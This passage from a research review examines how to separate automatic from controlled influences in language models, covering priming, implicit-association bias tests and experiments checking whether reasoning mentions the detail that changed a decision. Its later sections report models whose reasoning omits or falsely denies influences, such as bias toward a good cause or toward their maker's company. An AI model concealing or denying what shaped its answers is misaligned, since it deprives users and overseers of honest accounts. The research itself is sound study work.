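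It is also unclear what C means in a model that answers without written reasoning. The equations treat control as an event that happens on only some runs, but the same prompt produces essentially the same activations every time, and chance enters only when the program draws a token. C = .6 therefore cannot mean that the model found the praise on 60% of the runs of one prompt. With written reasoning, chance enters at every token, so the model may find the praise on some runs and miss it on others, which is closer to what the equations describe.

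Alternatively, the praise and the instruction may each add a fixed amount to the log-odds of picking the target. If the inclusion and exclusion instructions shift the log-odds by equal amounts in opposite directions, the plain version should fall midway between them on that scale. For the invented rates of 72% and 12%, the midpoint is 37%. The original equations predict 30%, provided that the model does not use the praise deliberately without being told to. Enough runs of the plain version could distinguish these predictions. The choice between the two accounts resembles the dispute between multinomial and signal detection models of human memory.

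### What models make easier

Some problems with the human experiments largely disappear when the subject is a model. A person remembers the inclusion test during the exclusion test, but a researcher can start every run of a model with a fresh context. Deleting the remark also gives an exact baseline for each scenario, as deleting race and gender did for Christian and Mazor.

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which adapts a classic experiment on social pressure, relies on a model's ability to answer the same question many times under identical conditions. With repeated answers, researchers can estimate a separate I and E for each scenario, whereas psychologists have to average over different people and words.

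If the answer is a single token and the model writes no reasoning, a researcher with access to token probabilities can read I and E directly, without sampling error. If the model writes reasoning first, the probability of an answer depends on which chain of thought it writes, so the researcher has to sample many chains and count the answers.

When control is perfect, C is 1, E is 0 and the formula for A divides zero by zero. Lyu and colleagues excluded five people whose answers all favoured outcomes, because the method cannot handle such answers. Models make this problem worse because they easily reach such extremes. In an online shopping experiment in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 always chose the product with the highest customer satisfaction rating. Putting more text between the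 remark and the request, or switching off written reasoning, might lower C enough to make A measurable.

### Taking away written reasoning

Even precise estimates would not show that C and A measure different processes. In people, the main evidence that they do is selective influence, since dividing attention lowered C but left A almost unchanged. The nearest equivalent for a model is limiting its written reasoning, which should lower C without affecting A.

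The researcher first has to make sure that the limit works. Kraishan requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens and recorded how many each model used. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 0, 437, 575 and 620. GPT-5.1 used none at the lowest setting and about 117 at each of the others, so a researcher who recorded only the requested limits would have treated three nearly identical conditions as different. DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model reasoned even when the limit was zero, and 79% of DeepSeek-R1's answers exceeded the limit of 1,024.

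Removing the text also does not remove all deliberation. Hagendorff and Fabi (2025), in *Beyond Chains of Thought*, gave 18 models problems that they had to solve before writing their first word. For example, a model had to reply in German if 4 + 7 was greater than 2 + 5, and otherwise in English. The problems were in English, so models also had to overcome a habit of replying in the same language. GPT-4.5 chose correctly about 75% of the time. Llama 4 Scout chose correctly 11.5% of the time, far below chance, probably because it kept replying in English. Some models can therefore solve a problem and override a habit without writing anything down. Limiting reasoning can still work as a manipulation, because it only has to reduce C, but nobody can assume that a model without a chain of thought is subject only to automatic influences.

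The flanker task comes closest to providing the necessary numbers. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) showed models a row of letters and asked them to respond to the middle one. The surrounding letters called for the same response as the middle letter on congruent trials and the opposite response on incongruent trials. As in Payne's weapon task, the two types of trial serve as the inclusion and exclusion conditions, so the published accuracies are enough to calculate C and A. I is the accuracy on congruent trials, and E is the error rate on incongruent ones.

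| Model | Correct, congruent | Correct, incongruent | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 94.4% | 47.1% | .42 | .90 |
| Llama, with reasoning | 97.7% | 91.0% | .89 | .80 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 91.7% | 63.8% | .56 | .81 |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 99.4% | 98.5% | .98 | .71 |

Reasoning greatly increased C in both models but lowered A by only about .10. This might suggest that the surrounding letters still influence the models and that reasoning mostly controls that influence, but the estimates are too unreliable to establish this. In the Qwen model with reasoning, A depends on a 1.5% error rate, and if accuracy on congruent trials had been 99.8% instead of 99.4%, A would be .88. The Llama comparison also involves two differently trained models, because the reasoning version was trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The calculation also counts every error as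 a response to the surrounding letters, although some errors may have had other causes.

Tasks where reasoning lowers accuracy raise a different difficulty. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), Liu, Geng and colleagues gave models 15 strings of letters from an artificial grammar and asked whether a new string belonged with them. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first. People can also do worse on such tasks when told to look for rules. The model may have kept its sense of which strings fitted and overruled it with bad rules, or the reasoning may have changed that sense. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these two possibilities, so the result is compatible with a stable automatic component but does not demonstrate one.

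Reasoning can also strengthen some influences and weaken others. Halimeh and colleagues had agents based on six models shop in a simulated grocery store. Each category offered two products, and the store favoured one by preselecting it or by presenting it as having the highest customer satisfaction. Each product was favoured in turn, so an agent that ignored the store's design would pick the favoured product half the time.

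With reasoning, agents kept the preselected product 86% of the time, down from 92% without it. For the satisfaction rating, the rate rose from 96% to 98%. The effect of reasoning varied widely between models. In Gemini 3.5 Flash, it reduced the rate for preselected products from 84% to 48%, eliminating their advantage. Halimeh and colleagues interpret the opposing results as support for two kinds of processing, an automatic one that reasoning corrects and a reflective one that reasoning strengthens. But a satisfaction rating is useful information that an agent could reasonably follow. Without inclusion and exclusion instructions, we also cannot tell whether Gemini became better at resisting the preselection or was no longer drawn to it.

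Blandfort and colleagues found a similar split. In the choices about which people to save, reasoning reduced the effect of cues such as the user's preference by 65% on average, but more than tripled the effect of examples in which someone had made the same kind of choice. The reasoning often treated these examples as evidence of a hidden rule. Written reasoning can therefore give an influence a new way to affect the choice, whereas dividing people's attention is supposed only to weaken deliberate control.

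*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) gives the most direct evidence against a clean separation. In its task, one of four buttons turned red 90% of the time and the others 50%. A model tried buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some unavailable in each round, and then had to name the button that turned red most often. The researchers fitted four quantities to its choices: how well it accumulated evidence, how closely its choices followed that evidence, how much it favoured certain buttons regardless of evidence, and how well it avoided unavailable buttons. More reasoning changed all four, and it weakened the preference for certain buttons, which is the nearest thing here to an automatic influence. Reasoning therefore did not affect only one process in this task, though the four quantities are not C and A, and a different analysis might find one that stays fixed.

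The best candidate for a stable component is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. Kraishan found it in all seven models, where it moved answers by 11 to 20% of the response scale, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce it. This stability could mean that anchoring is automatic, or that the models used their reasoning for something other than resisting the number. Claude Haiku 4.5 would be a good model for testing this because it can answer with no reasoning or with several hundred tokens of it. Researchers could ask the model to move its estimate towards the number in one condition and away from it in the other. If C and A measure different processes, more reasoning should raise only C, and a more extreme number should change only A.

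## Direct and indirect tests given to language models

Direct and indirect tests are simpler to give a model than inclusion and exclusion conditions, because the model does not have to follow an instruction to use or avoid anything. However, many studies that borrow this approach give only the indirect test, or pair it with a direct test about something else.

### Repetition priming

*Automatic or Controlled?* measured repetition priming in 15 open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, of which seven were base models and eight were instruction-tuned. The models classified 182 nouns, such as "tiger" and "bus", as living or nonliving. Each noun came up four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words between appearances, and the researchers cleared the context before starting on the next noun. They scored each answer by its margin:

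Margin = log P(correct) − log P(incorrect)

Priming, measured in logits, is the margin at a later appearance minus the margin at the first one.

By the fourth appearance, the base models had gained between 5.04 and 6.89, so the odds of a correct answer were at least 150 times higher. The number of words in between made no difference. Most instruction-tuned models gained less, and in five of the eight, priming fell significantly as the gap grew. In two of them, repetition made the correct answer less likely. The Qwen 2.5 family shows the contrast most clearly:

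| Size of Qwen 2.5 model | Gain, base version | Gain, instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | +5.18 | +3.78 |
| 3 billion | +5.59 | +3.31 |
| 7 billion | +5.52 | +2.31 |
| 14 billion | +5.32 | −4.14 |

Size alone does not explain the reversal. Phi-4 also has 14 billion parameters, and it gained 3.80, more than any other tuned model.

Forty people classified ten of the same words. Their average response time fell from 648 to 539 milliseconds between a word's first and fourth appearances. The improvement shrank with longer gaps between appearances, as it did in most tuned models, but repetition never slowed people down.

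In a second task, models completed sentences that gave only a weak clue, such as "James had to see his doctor about his", where the target word was "rash". Each of the 21 target words fitted four sentences. Priming raised the log-probability of the target by 2.11 to 4.12 in base models and by 0.61 to 1.85 in tuned ones. No model showed negative overall priming in this task. People gave the target word 11.2% of the time when they had not seen it before, and 41.7% of the time after three exposures.

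### What the repetition effect consists of

Much of the base models' gain in the classification task probably comes from copying. The context contains both the earlier words and the model's answers to them, so when "tiger" appears again, the model can repeat the answer written beside it earlier. When the researchers replaced the earlier answers with dots, the base models' average gain fell to 0.70, about 15% of the full effect.

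Practice may also contribute. A noun first appeared in a fresh context, but by its fourth appearance the model had between 6 and 48 earlier trials to learn the task from. A new word in the same position would be a better baseline, and one follow-up test comes close to providing it. The base version of Llama 3 learned to answer with the letters A and B, then the researchers swapped the letters. Its average margin was 0.98 before any practice. After the swap, the margin was 5.02 for words it had already classified and 4.02 for new words, so about three-quarters of the improvement also applied to new words. Practice could also hide a decay in base models, since a longer gap contains more examples of the task.

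The swap creates an opposition design, because copying the old letter would now give the wrong answer. The remaining advantage of 1.00 must therefore come from some other effect of earlier exposure to the word. Three of the seven base models showed a significant advantage of this kind, and none of the tuned models did.

The researchers also switched off the ten attention heads whose attention to a word's earlier appearances best predicted priming. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier positions to later ones. Switching off these ten cut the gain in base Llama 3 from 6.89 to 2.62, whereas switching off ten random heads lowered it only to 6.12. Attention to a word's earlier appearances therefore causes much of the base model's effect.

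In the tuned version of Llama 3, the gain fell only slightly, from 2.05 to 1.97. This result is harder to interpret because attention to earlier appearances hardly predicted priming in tuned models, with correlations below .12. The method may therefore have missed the heads that matter for priming.

### Whether "automatic" and "controlled" are the right labels

*Automatic or Controlled?* describes base models as automatic and tuned models as controlled, mainly because priming in tuned models depends on the surrounding context and on the gap since the item's earlier appearance. Neither property is evidence of control. The people in the study also showed less priming after longer gaps, but this does not mean they chose how fast to respond. An influence can depend heavily on context and still be impossible to stop. Showing control would require telling models to use or disregard the earlier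 appearance. The study did not include this test, and base models could not have taken it.

The researchers also mention the possibility that later training taught the tuned models to avoid repetition. This tendency should be strongest just after a word has appeared, which fits some of the results with missing answers. In those results, the tuned models' margins fell by 2.36 on average, and in five of the eight models the drop was largest when only one word came in between. With the answers in place, however, longer gaps made priming weaker or more negative, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

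The sentence task is also a problem for this explanation. An aversion to repetition should be most obvious there, because the model has to write the same word again, yet every tuned model became more likely to write it. A more specific habit might fit the results better. A tuned model may become less sure of an answer when the same question returns, because users who repeat a question often think the first answer was wrong. The sentence task never repeated a question, only the word that answered it. Researchers could test this idea by telling the model that some questions will repeat and that this does not mean its answers were wrong.

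The study did not include a direct test, which would have asked the models whether a word had appeared before. Many of them could probably have answered correctly, because the earlier text was still in the context. The results therefore show how repetition affects models, but not that it influences them in ways they cannot report.

### A rule that is still in the context

Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) set out to measure "unconscious" adaptation directly in *IMPLICITMEMBENCH*. They gave 17 models 300 short conversations, 100 for each of three kinds of memory.

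In the procedural items, the model learned a rule from one to three examples, such as that a made-up command takes the destination before the source. After 10 to 15 exchanges of distracting conversation, it received a request that called for the rule without mentioning it. In the conditioning items, something repeatedly went wrong in the same circumstances. For example, a tool failed every time the user asked the model to "run diagnostics", and the model passed if it later avoided the tool or gave a warning.

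The priming items compared two versions of a conversation, one with a vivid passage on a theme such as deep-sea exploration and one with a dry passage on a topic such as library classification. The model then did a creative task, such as inventing names for a piece of software, and a second model scored how much the theme showed in the response.

DeepSeek-R1 had the best overall score of the models, 65.3%. It scored 76.3% on the procedural items, 69.7% on conditioning and 49.9% on priming. Claude Opus 4.1 did slightly better on the procedural items (76.7%) but much worse on conditioning (41.7%). Five doctoral students in computer science took the test, and all scored 100% on every part.

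It is doubtful that this is implicit memory, because the rule is still in the context when the model needs it. People completing word stems can no longer see the list they studied, but the model still has the whole conversation as input and can look up the rule like anything else the user said. Applying an instruction from 15 exchanges ago is usually a good example of deliberate behaviour. The test is indirect because the final request does not mention the rule, but this does not show how the model came to apply it.

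Several of the results suggest deliberate use. Average procedural accuracy fell from 58.4% to 50.1% when the distracting text grew from about 200 to 500 tokens, but only to 49.5% at 2,000 tokens, as one would expect if the model can still look up the rule. The six highest-scoring models can all reason in writing before they answer, which should help little on a test of unintended effects. Storing the theme in a separate memory tool raised DeepSeek-R1's priming score from 49.9 to 75.4 but lowered a small Qwen model's score from 44.1 to 30.0. Qin and colleagues take such uneven gains as evidence that implicit memory is more than retrieval, but the gains could equally mean that some models make better use of a retrieved note than others.

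The human scores are also hard to accept as a measure of implicit memory. The scoring guide for priming stops at 95, so a score of 100% must be on some other scale. If all five people showed the theme perfectly, they had probably worked out what responses were expected.

A model can also fail a conditioning item for a sensible reason. For example, it might later retry a tool that has failed three times because someone may have repaired it.

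Text in the context can still have an automatic influence, but a different test is needed to show it. The researcher could tell the model that the diagnostics tool now works and that it should ignore the earlier errors. If the model still avoided the tool more often than it would without those errors, their influence would be automatic. The researcher could also put the experience into the model's training, so that the model has no text to look up.

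Models sometimes do well on the direct test and badly on the indirect one. Many assistants store notes about a user outside the context and search them when a request arrives. In *Keep It InMind*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) tested six such memory systems on 125 facts. In one example, a user had mentioned an allergy to tree nuts. The direct test was a question about what the user was allergic to, and the indirect test was a request for a recipe for macarons, which normally contain almond flour.

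The best system recalled 100% of the facts when asked, but none of the six applied more than 14.4% of them on the indirect test. When the researchers put the fact in the context, the same underlying model, GPT-5-mini, applied it 84.0% of the time. The fault lay in the search, which gave the model the relevant note for at most 12% of the indirect requests because the notes did not resemble the requests, as with a note about nuts and a request for macarons.

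This comparison meets the information criterion from the human research because both tests depend on the same fact. It also shows that a gap between the tests need not reflect two kinds of memory, or anything inside the model. However, the indirect scores need a baseline, because a system can pass some indirect tests without finding the fact. A simpler search system passed 9.6% of them but had found the fact for only 0.8%.

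### Word associations and bias

Indirect tests are most common in research on bias. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words with two keys, each of which stands for two categories. If someone responds faster when "flower" shares a key with "pleasant" than with "unpleasant", researchers assume that the person associates flowers with pleasantness. Many people who say they have no prejudice still respond faster to stereotyped combinations.

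Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted this test for models, using word choices instead of response times. They gave a model a list of words and asked it to write one of two labels beside each. For a list of arts and science subjects with the labels "girl" and "boy", the score is:

Bias = (share of "girl" subjects that are arts) + (share of "boy" subjects that are sciences) − 1

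A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means every pair follows the stereotype. In one answer, GPT-4 gave each label to seven subjects, and five of the seven fitted the stereotype in each case, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another, it wrote "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones, which gave a score of 1. Across eight models, the researchers found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

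GPT-4 appeared almost unbiased on direct tests. When a question did not give enough information to choose between two people, it gave that as its answer 98% of the time. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports a similar contrast in seven models, which showed no bias when asked directly but mostly paired negative words with "transgender".

The contrast between GPT-4's direct and indirect tests is weak by the information criterion. The direct questions require a conclusion about a person, such as which of two unemployed people did not work hard enough, while the word test only requires choosing which words go together. A model may have learned that "wedding" appears near women's names more often than near men's without drawing any conclusion about a particular woman.

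The tests also allow different answers. A model can say that a direct question lacks information, but it must choose in the word test. Bai and colleagues found that such differences affect the results. GPT-4 often followed the stereotype when it had to divide two subjects or jobs between two people, but it was less biased when it considered one person at a time. For example, it then approved of women studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100%.

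The word test may also exaggerate weak associations. A model writes its list in order, so once it has written "horrible–black" and "lovely–white", it may continue the pattern. A slight initial preference could then produce a score of 1. The pairs in a list are therefore not independent evidence. Asking about each word in a separate prompt would prevent this.

The same problem affects the link between associations and decisions. Each one-point increase in word bias was associated with about 2.7 times higher odds of a discriminatory decision. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so the word pairs it had just written may have influenced its decisions.

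It is unclear whether models can report these biases. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its own responses, it mostly failed to notice a problem. But in an example from *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its word pairs as soon as the user asked "could you be wrong?" The wording of a direct test can therefore affect how sensitive the test appears, just as it can with people. This question suggests that something is wrong, so a researcher would have to ask it after unbiased lists as well to find out whether the model recognises bias or is only responding to the suggestion.

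### Separating refusals from mistakes

Models sometimes refuse to answer questions about sensitive groups, which can look like bias or hide it. To deal with this, Cohen and Kincaid (2026) analyse refusals and mistakes separately in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*.

Their task is closer to the original human test because each question has a correct answer. The model sees a word such as "salary" and chooses between two pairs of categories. On congruent trials the options are "male + career" and "female + family", and on incongruent trials they are "female + career" and "male + family". The pair containing "career" is correct on both kinds of trial, which work like those in Payne's weapon task.

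The first stage of the analysis estimates how often a model gives a valid answer. The second uses only valid answers and calculates the interference:

ΔP = P(correct | congruent) − P(correct | incongruent)

Suppose a model answers every congruent trial correctly, refuses 10% of the incongruent trials and gets the rest right. If the researcher counts refusals as mistakes, ΔP is .10, although the model never chose a wrong pair. The two-stage analysis gives a ΔP of 0 and reports the refusals separately. But it can miss a bias, because a model may refuse the very trials it would have got wrong.

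In practice, refusals made little difference. Three models answered 960 trials, and the estimated rate of valid answers was above 98% for each model and topic. Interference varied more:

| Model | ΔP, gender and career | ΔP, gender and science |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .086 | .020 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .017 | .002 |
| GPT-5 | .004 | .001 |

The estimate of .086 for Claude has a 95% interval of .026 to .173. With 80 incongruent trials, that is about seven extra mistakes, so a few unusual words could greatly affect the estimate, although the analysis allows for differences between words.

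The stereotype led Claude to make mistakes on a task that did not call for it, which is better evidence of an automatic influence than a word association score. The evidence is still incomplete because nobody told the model to disregard gender. GPT-5 may still have the associations despite its near-zero results, since a model may follow a stereotype when there is no right answer and ignore it when there is one.

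### Giving people the models' test

Researchers often call the word association test for language models a measure of implicit bias because it resembles the test used on people. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, checked this by giving the models' version to people. Straattaal is a way of speaking Dutch that borrows words, such as "doekoe" (money), from languages including Sranan and Moroccan languages.

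The researchers first gave 83 people the standard timed test and a direct one. In the timed test, people were quicker when Straattaal words shared a key with names such as Mohamed and Samira, which suggest a migration background. In the direct test, they used sliders to rate how strongly they associated Straattaal and standard Dutch with such a background, and the two ratings differed by an average of 45 points out of 100. The correlation between people's results on the two tests was weak (.19) and not significant.

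Seven models took a word association test with 75 Straattaal words and their standard equivalents. Average scores ranged from 0.05 for Qwen3-30B to 0.87 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-5.1 at 0.80.

Forty other people did the same kind of task with six words of each type. Their average score was 0.84, and in 100 of the 160 completed tests they assigned every Straattaal word to the person with a migration background and every standard word to the other. Oldenhof and colleagues think that people noticed the two types of word and sorted them by category. That would be a deliberate strategy, and the test would then have measured what people were willing to say, without asking them outright. An indirect test therefore does not necessarily measure automatic processing, and a model's score on the word test does not show that its bias is automatic.

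The direct and indirect tests in this study match unusually well because both measure the association between Straattaal and migration background. Five of the seven models showed the association on both tests, so there is no reason to think they hid it. Qwen3-30B showed almost none on the word test and the opposite association in its ratings. Only Gemma-3-12B showed a clear association on the word test (0.48) but none in its ratings, which differed by an average of −2 points. This may be a dissociation, but the two scores are on different scales.

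Across the models, the two tests had a correlation of .58, compared with .19 in people. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that models may lack people's division between automatic and deliberate processing, so that both tests draw on the same learned associations. However, the two correlations are not entirely comparable, because the .58 includes runs in which the researchers told a model to answer as someone who does or does not speak Straattaal. Answering as a speaker generally weakened the association on both tests, which would raise the correlation between them. This weakening also suggests that instructions can partly control the association.

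### Matching the direct test to the indirect one

Apsel and Jones (2026) come closer to a dissociation, using words unrelated to social groups, in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*. "Cause" and "restore" are fairly neutral words, but people mostly write about causing bad things and restoring good ones. Four models rated four words of each kind directly, and none gave significantly different ratings to the two groups. But on the word association test, the models tended to pair words like "restore" with pleasant words and words like "cause" with unpleasant ones.

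Both tests concern how positive a word is, so the information they test matches reasonably well, but their sensitivity does not. The direct test compared only four words with four others, whereas the indirect result came from 200 runs. Even with so few words, the direct test's difference for Claude Opus 4.1 was close to significant (p = .069). Nobody tested whether the two results differed from each other, and Meyen and colleagues identified this same omission as an error in human experiments.

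Turning on written reasoning had no significant effect on these associations, but it greatly reduced social bias in some models. Claude Opus 4.1's average score across 15 stereotypes fell from 0.59 to 0.18. Two OpenAI models, one with reasoning and one without, differed similarly, but the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may bring in values the models learned in training, which include avoiding stereotypes but not avoiding the connotations of "cause". If so, the social associations can be at least partly corrected in some models. The experiment does not show whether the remaining associations would persist if a model were told to set them aside.

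Models can also succeed at a task without the knowledge that a direct test measures. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) had models play text games with hidden rules. The models that could state the rules better also tended to play more efficiently, but the correlation was only .54, compared with .85 in people. Some models may have succeeded by recalling similar examples instead of working out a rule, in which case they would fail a question about the rule, like the volunteers who judged parcels by their red borders. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) asked models narrower questions about an artificial language, such as which letters could not appear twice in a row. Such questions can detect partial knowledge that a request for the whole rule would miss.

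A researcher could easily build a matched direct test for the experiment with "cause" and "restore" by showing the model both words and asking which is more positive, with no option to call them equal. For the indirect test, the researcher would show the same words and ask which goes better with "happiness". Each prompt would contain one question, both tests would have the same number of runs, and both scores would be the percentage of answers that favoured "restore". If the indirect percentage were reliably further above 50% than the direct percentage, the word's connotations would be affecting the model's choices more than its direct answers show.

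## Experiments that change one detail and check whether the reasoning mentions it

Researchers can look for an unverbalised influence without asking the model about it. They give the model two versions of a request that differ in one detail, such as the sentence about religion in the loan application, and compare the answers. If the detail changes the answers, they check whether the model's reasoning cites it as a reason.

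### From planted hints to ordinary details

Barez and colleagues describe an early experiment of this kind, published in 2023. Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after showing them examples, and reordered the options in the examples so that the correct answer was always in the same position. The models often chose that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their reasoning never mentioned the pattern and gave other arguments for the wrong answers.

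In 2025, Chen and colleagues put an answer in the prompt, such as "the answer is C". The models usually chose that answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Betley and colleagues point out that newer models often ignore such hints, which leaves less influence to study. A hint also stands out from the rest of the prompt, so a model may mention it more readily than it would the tone of an application. Recent experiments therefore mostly use details that could occur in ordinary requests.

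### Searching for influences nobody has suggested

Turpin and Chen had to decide in advance which influence to test. Arcuschin and colleagues automated this choice. For the loan task, their program sorts 2,500 applications into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 applications and lists details that might sway a biased person, such as religion or writing style. The program does not give o3 the tested model's decisions, so o3 cannot fit its list to them.

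For each detail, another model writes two versions of an application, for example one mentioning a majority religion and one mentioning a minority religion. A third model discards details whose versions also differ in other ways. In the loan task, 152 of the 256 candidate details remained after this check and the removal of duplicates.

The tested model first decides the original applications, and the program drops any detail that the reasoning cites more than 30% of the time. The model then decides both versions of each pair, starting with 200 pairs and continuing in stages. If it approves one version and rejects the other, the pair counts as a flip. The program also drops any detail that the reasoning cites in more than 30% of flips.

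To find out whether a detail influenced the decisions, the researchers use McNemar's test, which ignores pairs that did not flip. If the detail makes no difference, flips should be equally common in both directions. With b flips in one direction and c in the other, the test calculates:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Suppose 1,000 pairs produce 61 flips in favour of the minority religion and 24 in favour of the majority religion. The approval rates then differ by 37 in 1,000, or 3.7 percentage points, and z is 37 / √85, or about 4.0. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 6 times in 100,000.

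Testing many details makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck, so the researchers divide the usual 5% limit by the number of details tested (a Bonferroni correction). 84 details were tested in Claude Sonnet 4's loan run, so each needed a p-value below about 0.0006, with stricter limits in the early stages. The real effect of religion was also 3.7 points, with a p-value below one in a million.

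The method found 52 unverbalised influences across seven models and three tasks (loans, hiring and university admissions). These influences changed acceptance rates by an average of 3.4 percentage points. All the gender influences favoured women, and all the racial ones favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training against discrimination may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this.

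Most of the details that changed decisions appeared in the reasoning. In the loan task, 99 details significantly affected QwQ-32B's decisions, and the model cited 96 of them often enough for the program to drop them. A model built on the same base without QwQ's reasoning training cited 104 of 107. Reasoning training therefore made little difference here. By contrast, Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned planted hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the more conventional DeepSeek-V3.

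The researchers also tested the method on biases they had planted. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants and to either state this in its reasoning or hide it. The method found 85% of the hidden biases and correctly dropped all the stated ones.

### Small effects and single decisions

Claude cited religion in 12.4% of the flips, which counts as unverbalised under a 30% limit but would not under a 10% limit. The 10% limit would also exclude QwQ-32B's preference for Spanish speakers (cited in 11.8% of flips) and Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for female university applicants (10.9%). It would keep Claude's preference for minority ethnic groups (1.7%) and the two Gemma models' preferences for formal writing (2.4%) and fluent English (1.0%).

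Most details are not close to either limit. Of the details that produced flips, the reasoning cited 55.5% in more than half of the flips and 25.3% in a tenth or fewer. How often the reasoning cites a detail also depends on the task. It almost never mentioned the effect of English proficiency in loan decisions, but cited it 79% of the time in hiring.

A more serious objection is that an average effect of 3.7 points may not be visible in any single decision. The model's answers vary by chance, and the researchers collected only one answer to each version. In the invented example above, chance could account for 24 flips in each direction, in which case religion would have caused only 37 of the 85. In the other 48, religion would have had no influence for the model to report.

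Even a perfectly candid model would then cite religion in only 44% of flips. A rate of 12.4% would mean that the model cited religion in about 11 flips. Even if all 11 were among the 37 that religion caused, the model would still have left religion out of the other 26, so the objection reduces the omission but does not eliminate it.

Chance may explain a larger share of the flips in some of the published cases. Gemini admitted female applicants 4.3 percentage points more often across 1,290 pairs. This difference and its p-value of 0.00012 imply that the decision flipped in about 208 pairs, and gender needs to explain only 55 of those flips, or about 27%. A model that cited gender in all 55 and nowhere else would fall below the 30% limit, and the method would wrongly call the influence unverbalised. For Claude's preference for minority ethnic groups, ethnicity needs to explain 60% of the flips.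 Claude cited it in only 1.7% of them, so the evidence of omission is much stronger.

The influence may also raise the chance of approval slightly for every applicant without deciding any one case. It would then be unreasonable to expect the reasoning to cite religion as the reason for a decision. Researchers could check this by running both versions of each application many times. If the religious sentence raised approval from 20% to 80% for a few applicants and had no effect on the rest, the reasoning in those few cases should mention it.

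### Estimates that favour a good cause

Larger effects make omissions easier to establish. In the task that includes the giraffe question, Betley and colleagues asked models for their most accurate estimates of nine quantities that are hard to look up. They first found each model's median estimate and used it as the threshold for a bet. In half of the runs with a bet, an estimate above the threshold sent a donation to a good cause and an estimate below it sent the donation to a bad one. In the other half, the causes were swapped.

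A model that ignores the bet should land on the good side half the time, so the researchers define:

Bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5)

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, which means around 90% of their estimates favoured the good cause. GPT-5.6 had a bias of 0.16, with 58% of its estimates favouring the good cause.

The researchers could not tell which estimates were biased, so they estimated how many were. They assumed that some estimates are unaffected by the bet and split evenly, while the rest always land on the good side. With a bias of 0.8, 80 of every 100 estimates are biased and the other 20 split evenly, so 90 land on the good side.

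For each model, they then calculated the smallest number of denials that had to be false. Suppose the reasoning for those 90 estimates contains an admission of bias in 20 cases, a mention of possible bias in 15, no mention of bias in 10 and a denial in 45. Even if all 45 estimates without a denial were biased, 35 of the denials would have to be false to reach a total of 80 biased estimates. This result depends on the assumption about how biased estimates behave. Half of the 80 might have landed on the good side anyway, so the bet may have changed the side of only 40 estimates. If only those 40 count, none of the denials in this example has to be false.

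The results differed greatly between model families. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 often admitted adjusting an estimate to help the good cause. Claude models mostly denied any influence, as Opus 4.6 did in the giraffe example. Most of the reasoning from commercial models was available only as summaries, but the researchers also checked the full text for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 acknowledged the influence even less often in the full text than in the summaries.

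The results do not show which models are more honest. GPT-5.6 may have shown less bias because it had a weaker preference about the donation. The researchers also developed most of their tasks on Claude models, which makes those models more likely to show a bias.

Other tasks tested whether models favour the company that made them. In one, a user asked for research papers to help choose between an interesting job and a better-paid one at another company. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can reshape dull jobs in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Nobody could notice this difference from a single answer, because citing the paper is reasonable in either case.

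### Whether a model can report the influence

Changing one detail can show that it affected the answer and that the reasoning left it out, but not whether the model would have reported the influence if asked. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Did the Model Use That?* by having models end each answer with a line naming any supplied information they had relied on, or "none".

The researchers define influence by whether removing a detail usually changes the model's answer. Suppose a user suggests an answer to a trivia question and the model gives that answer. The researchers remove the suggestion and ask the question four more times. They count the suggestion as influential if the model gives the suggested answer at most once, and as not influential if it gives that answer at least three times, because it would probably have said the same anyway. They do not score cases where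 it gives the answer twice.

This definition applies to individual answers, but four repetitions leave some uncertainty. If a model would give the suggested answer half the time without help, then by chance the definition would label the suggestion influential in 31% of cases and not influential in another 31%.

A good report credits influential suggestions and leaves out the others. The researchers therefore average the percentage of influential suggestions that a model credits and the percentage of non-influential ones that it leaves out. A model that always credits suggestions, never credits them, or guesses at random scores 50%.

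None of 11 frontier models scored above 66%. Nine of them credited only 1 to 31% of the suggestions that influenced them. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so its frequent acknowledgements are weak evidence of what influenced it.

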